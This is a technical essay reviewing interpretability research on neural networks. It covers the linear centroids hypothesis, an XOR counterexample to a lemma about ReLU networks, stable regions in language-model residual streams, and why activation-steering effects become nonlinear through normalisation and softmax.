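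Some evidence suggests that a vector's direction matters more than its length. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) finds that residual-stream vectors vary mainly in direction across structured prompt sets. But this is the direction of the whole vector, which can change with any of the features in it, so the finding doesn't show that each concept has its own direction.

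### The Linear Centroids Hypothesis

*The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (Walker, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) proposes that features are directions among centroids, not among activations. An input's centroid is the sum of the rows of the Jacobian of some part of the network, evaluated at that input. Inputs with similar centroids undergo similar processing, so the hypothesis is about which local affine map applies, not the trivial fact that the map is affine. It also extends to transformers, because any differentiable network has a Jacobian.

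The centroid, like the output's gradient, changes from one region to the next by a multiple of the gradient of the switching neuron's pre-activation. That gradient is perpendicular to the boundary, so if the centroids of successive regions lie on a line, the boundaries between them are parallel. A feature in this sense is a bundle of parallel boundaries. Walker and colleagues trained a small network on a star-shaped figure, and the network's boundaries bunch in this way along the figure's edges.

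Centroids alone don't determine the full partition. For a single layer, they determine the regions when combined with one more number per region, called a radius, but Walker and colleagues note in their paper on sparse data that this fails for several layers together.

The main test used FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten classes. The researchers gave each picture one of ten colours and varied how closely colour followed class. They trained five networks at each of six levels of correlation, then trained linear probes to predict the colour from either the activations or the centroids. Probes on activations could predict the colour even when it was random and so useless for the task, whereas probes on centroids could predict it only to the extent that it was correlated with class.

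This shows that centroids discard a detail that the task doesn't need, but it is less clear that they reveal what the network uses. At full correlation, colour and class are the same variable, so a probe that identifies the class will also predict the colour, even if the network ignores colour. Testing the probe on recoloured pictures would show whether it detects colour or only class.

Summing the rows also means that two networks with identical predictions can have quite different centroids, which is a problem for a method meant to reflect what influences the output. The centroid of a classifier is the gradient of the sum of its outputs. Adding the same function to all ten outputs would add ten times that function's gradient to the centroid. It would leave every probability unchanged, because softmax, which turns outputs into probabilities, depends only on the differences between outputs.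 Centroids still depend on which hidden neurons are on, and this may be why they work as well as they do.

Walker and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on activations and on centroids from the last feed-forward block of the vision models DINOv2 and DINOv3. They used Imagenette, a ten-class set of photographs, and let 8 to 64 features be active at a time. The features from centroids worked better for classifying unseen photographs, and more of them were active on those photographs.

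They also matched each DINOv2 feature to its closest DINOv3 feature. Many features from activations had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4 with their closest match, while those from centroids matched much more closely. They take the low cosines as a sign of spurious features, but a real feature could also have a low cosine, because there is no particular reason for two separately trained models to use the same axes. For the same reason, the close match between centroid features needs an explanation.

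Earlier researchers had found a neuron in GPT2-Large responsible for predicting the word "an". To test whether centroids could help locate it, each neuron in the feed-forward block of layer 31 was scored by how much changing it alters the centroid, averaged over 256 points near the activation for a prompt about picking an apple. The known neuron, number 892, was at the 99.8th percentile. The block has 5,120 neurons, so the score narrows the search to about ten candidates. This is useful, though the test covered only one neuron and one prompt.

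The score can't directly measure the neuron's effect on the prediction. The centroid is the gradient of the sum of the block's output coordinates, and that sum doesn't affect any later layer because GPT-2's normalisation subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates before rescaling it. Removing a neuron changes the centroid by the neuron's input weights, multiplied by its slope and by the sum of its output weights. Neurons with large input weights and steep slopes therefore tend to score highly, and important neurons may also tend to have these properties.

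The final comparison used Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained to distinguish likely from unlikely text transferred better to distinguishing true from false statements when they used centroids. This could be an advantage of centroids, or evidence that they mix plausibility with truth. Walker and colleagues report that centroids add 10 to 15% to computing time. That matches the vision experiment (8.7 seconds against 7.8), but for Llama, extraction took about five times as long (2,329 seconds against 470).

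### When no single neuron separates two concepts

Walker and colleagues support their hypothesis with a lemma about ReLU networks. According to the lemma, if a network represents two sets of inputs as distinct features, the activations for those inputs must form separate linear directions in some layer, but such directions don't guarantee distinct features. The second claim is correct because a later layer with zero weights, for instance, can erase any separation.

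The proof of the first half has a gap. Its first step is that the two sets must have different activation patterns, and its second is that at least one neuron must therefore be on for all of one set and off for all of the other. The second step doesn't follow from the first, as a network with four neurons shows. The first layer has pre-activations x and y, and outputs h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(y). The second layer has pre-activations s = h₁ + h₂ − 0.5 and t = h₁ + h₂ − 1.5, and the network's output is ReLU(s) − 3 ReLU(t).

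| Input (x, y) | Set | x | y | s | t | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | A | on | on | on | on | 0 |
| (−1, −1) | A | off | off | off | off | 0 |
| (1, −1) | B | on | off | on | off | 0.5 |
| (−1, 1) | B | off | on | on | off | 0.5 |

This is the XOR problem, in which the answer depends on whether two signs agree. The network separates sets A and B perfectly, and no activation pattern occurs in both. But every neuron is on for one member of A and off for the other, so no single neuron separates A from B.

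The lemma's conclusion still holds for this network, since the second layer's activations are linearly separable. It holds whenever an affine rule on the output separates the sets, because the output is affine in the last hidden layer. It may not hold if different patterns are enough to count as different features. For example, if h₁ and h₂ are the outputs, set A gives (1, 1) and (0, 0), and set B gives (1, 0) and (0, 1). The two pairs have the same midpoint, so no line can separate them. No line can separate the inputs either.

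Although the gap does not undermine the experiments, it matters to anyone trying to find a concept by looking for its boundary, because the information may lie in a combination of neuron states that no single boundary captures.

### Stable regions in the residual stream

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, looked for regions by measuring behaviour instead of counting switches. They took the residual-stream vectors, A and B, that two prompts produce at the last token after the first layer. They ran the rest of the model on 50 evenly spaced points between A and B and recorded how far the final activations were from those for A. They tested OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

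For dissimilar prompts, such as "The house at the end of the street was" followed by either "very" or "in", the output barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts stable regions. The output was measured before activations are turned into word probabilities, so the final softmax can't have caused the jump.

In tests on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jumps were sharper in larger models and later in training. At random initialisation, the curves were nearly straight. Results were similar in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

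Stable regions seem to be far larger than polytopes. In Qwen2-0.5B, a path typically crossed one stable boundary, while hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer alone had different signs at its two ends. Janiak and colleagues describe their evidence about size as indirect. The comparison is also loose because Qwen2 has gated units, so the sign changes don't separate affine pieces. The results still show that thousands of sign changes can have little combined effect on one part of a path and that the output can change sharply on another.

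The training result adds to the earlier evidence that region counts are a poor measure of nonlinearity. A random network has many boundaries but is still nearly linear along these paths, while a trained one can concentrate most of its change in a short stretch of the path. When it does, the gradient at A predicts almost no change, so the first-order error is nearly as large as the whole change.

It is less certain whether stable regions correspond to meanings. When the researchers sorted pairs of prompts by the steepest part of the curve, the two prompts in each of the gentlest pairs always ended in the same token, and some were unrelated sentences that both ended in "the". After one layer, the vector at the last position probably still depends mostly on the last token, so two such prompts start close together. Any smooth function looks linear over a short enough step, and scaling the curves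 to end at 1 hides how small the change was. The near-straight curves for similar prompts might mean that both prompts lie in one stable region, or only that the path between them was short. When the researchers repeated the test at layer 7, the curves were smoother but still had a clear jump.

### How far steering stays linear

Steering adds a vector v to the residual stream with some strength α. Normalisation limits the range of α over which the effect can grow in proportion to α. If v is at right angles to the current activation, and α is the length of the added vector as a fraction of the activation's length, then the component along v after rescaling to length 1 is α/√(1 + α²), which is close to α only when α is small.

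| Strength α | Angle turned | Component along v after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.7° | 0.100 |
| 0.3 | 16.7° | 0.287 |
| 0.5 | 26.6° | 0.447 |
| 1 | 45° | 0.707 |
| 2 | 63.4° | 0.894 |

The response is within about 4% of a straight line up to α = 0.3 and falls 29% below it at α = 1. The component can't exceed 1, however large α becomes. A single normalisation step produces this effect before any neuron's activation or attention weight changes.

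Some recent work reports strength in these relative units, which makes results easier to compare. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) varies α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. It uses relative units because the length of residual-stream vectors differs greatly between layers and models, so a fixed absolute strength could be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another.

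Whether steering has a linear effect also depends on which output is measured. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyses a simplified model in which token scores are a linear function of the activation vector. Steering then changes every score linearly, but the probabilities change nonlinearly. Each token has a log-odds value M, which measures how much more likely it is after text that expresses the concept than after text that doesn't. At strength α, a token's probability is proportional to its original probability times e^(αM). As α increases, the probability rises while the token's M is above the average M of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities, and falls once that average exceeds the token's M.

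Suppose "brilliant" has M = 2 and a probability of 1%, "good" has M = 1 and a probability of 19%, and all other words have M = 0 and a combined probability of 80%. At α = 2, "good" rises to 51% and "brilliant" to 20%. At α = 4, "good" falls to 25% and "brilliant" rises to 73%. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most tokens rise and fall in this way, and that words belonging to the target concept peak later than other words. The total probability of the concept follows an S-shaped curve. They report that experiments on eleven language models support the theory.

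A curve that rises and falls is therefore not evidence against a linear representation, because softmax produces it even when the scores are exactly linear. To test linearity, one should plot the difference between two words' scores before softmax. The simplified model has no layers after the steering point, so it doesn't show how far that difference stays linear in a real transformer. The jumps that Janiak and colleagues found suggest that it may stay linear only over a short distance when the change is made in an early layer.

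*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes tests on Qwen3.6-27B in which the same vector was added throughout the text. At layer 32, the shift in activations grew steadily with the vector's coefficient, but at high coefficients the text became less coherent. Part of that growth probably comes from the method itself, since a larger coefficient makes the added vector longer, which moves the activations further at the layer where it is added.

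Changing attention can produce an even more abrupt response. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) steers by scaling the keys, the vectors that attention compares when it sets its weights. The effect saturated almost at once, whereas steering more layers gave a smooth response. Softmax could explain the saturation, because once nearly all the weight is on the chosen tokens, further scaling changes little.

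A steering vector can also fail because no single direction suits all inputs. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested steering in Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of questions about behaviour and personality. He made each steering vector by averaging the activation differences between examples with and without a behaviour. Steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed in similar directions, and when examples with and without the behaviour were further apart along the average direction. Braun concludes that steering fails when a straight direction approximates the behaviour poorly. Similarly, *Curveball Steering* (2026) found that steering along a curve helped most where the activations lay on strongly curved surfaces.

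Braun's result could have causes other than curvature. If a model barely represents a behaviour, or if the example pairs differ in many irrelevant ways, the differences will also point in scattered directions and steering will be unreliable. Braun also found that seven ways of writing the prompts gave clearly different vectors for the same behaviour, and that these worked about equally well. A vector that works therefore isn't necessarily the model's only direction for the concept.
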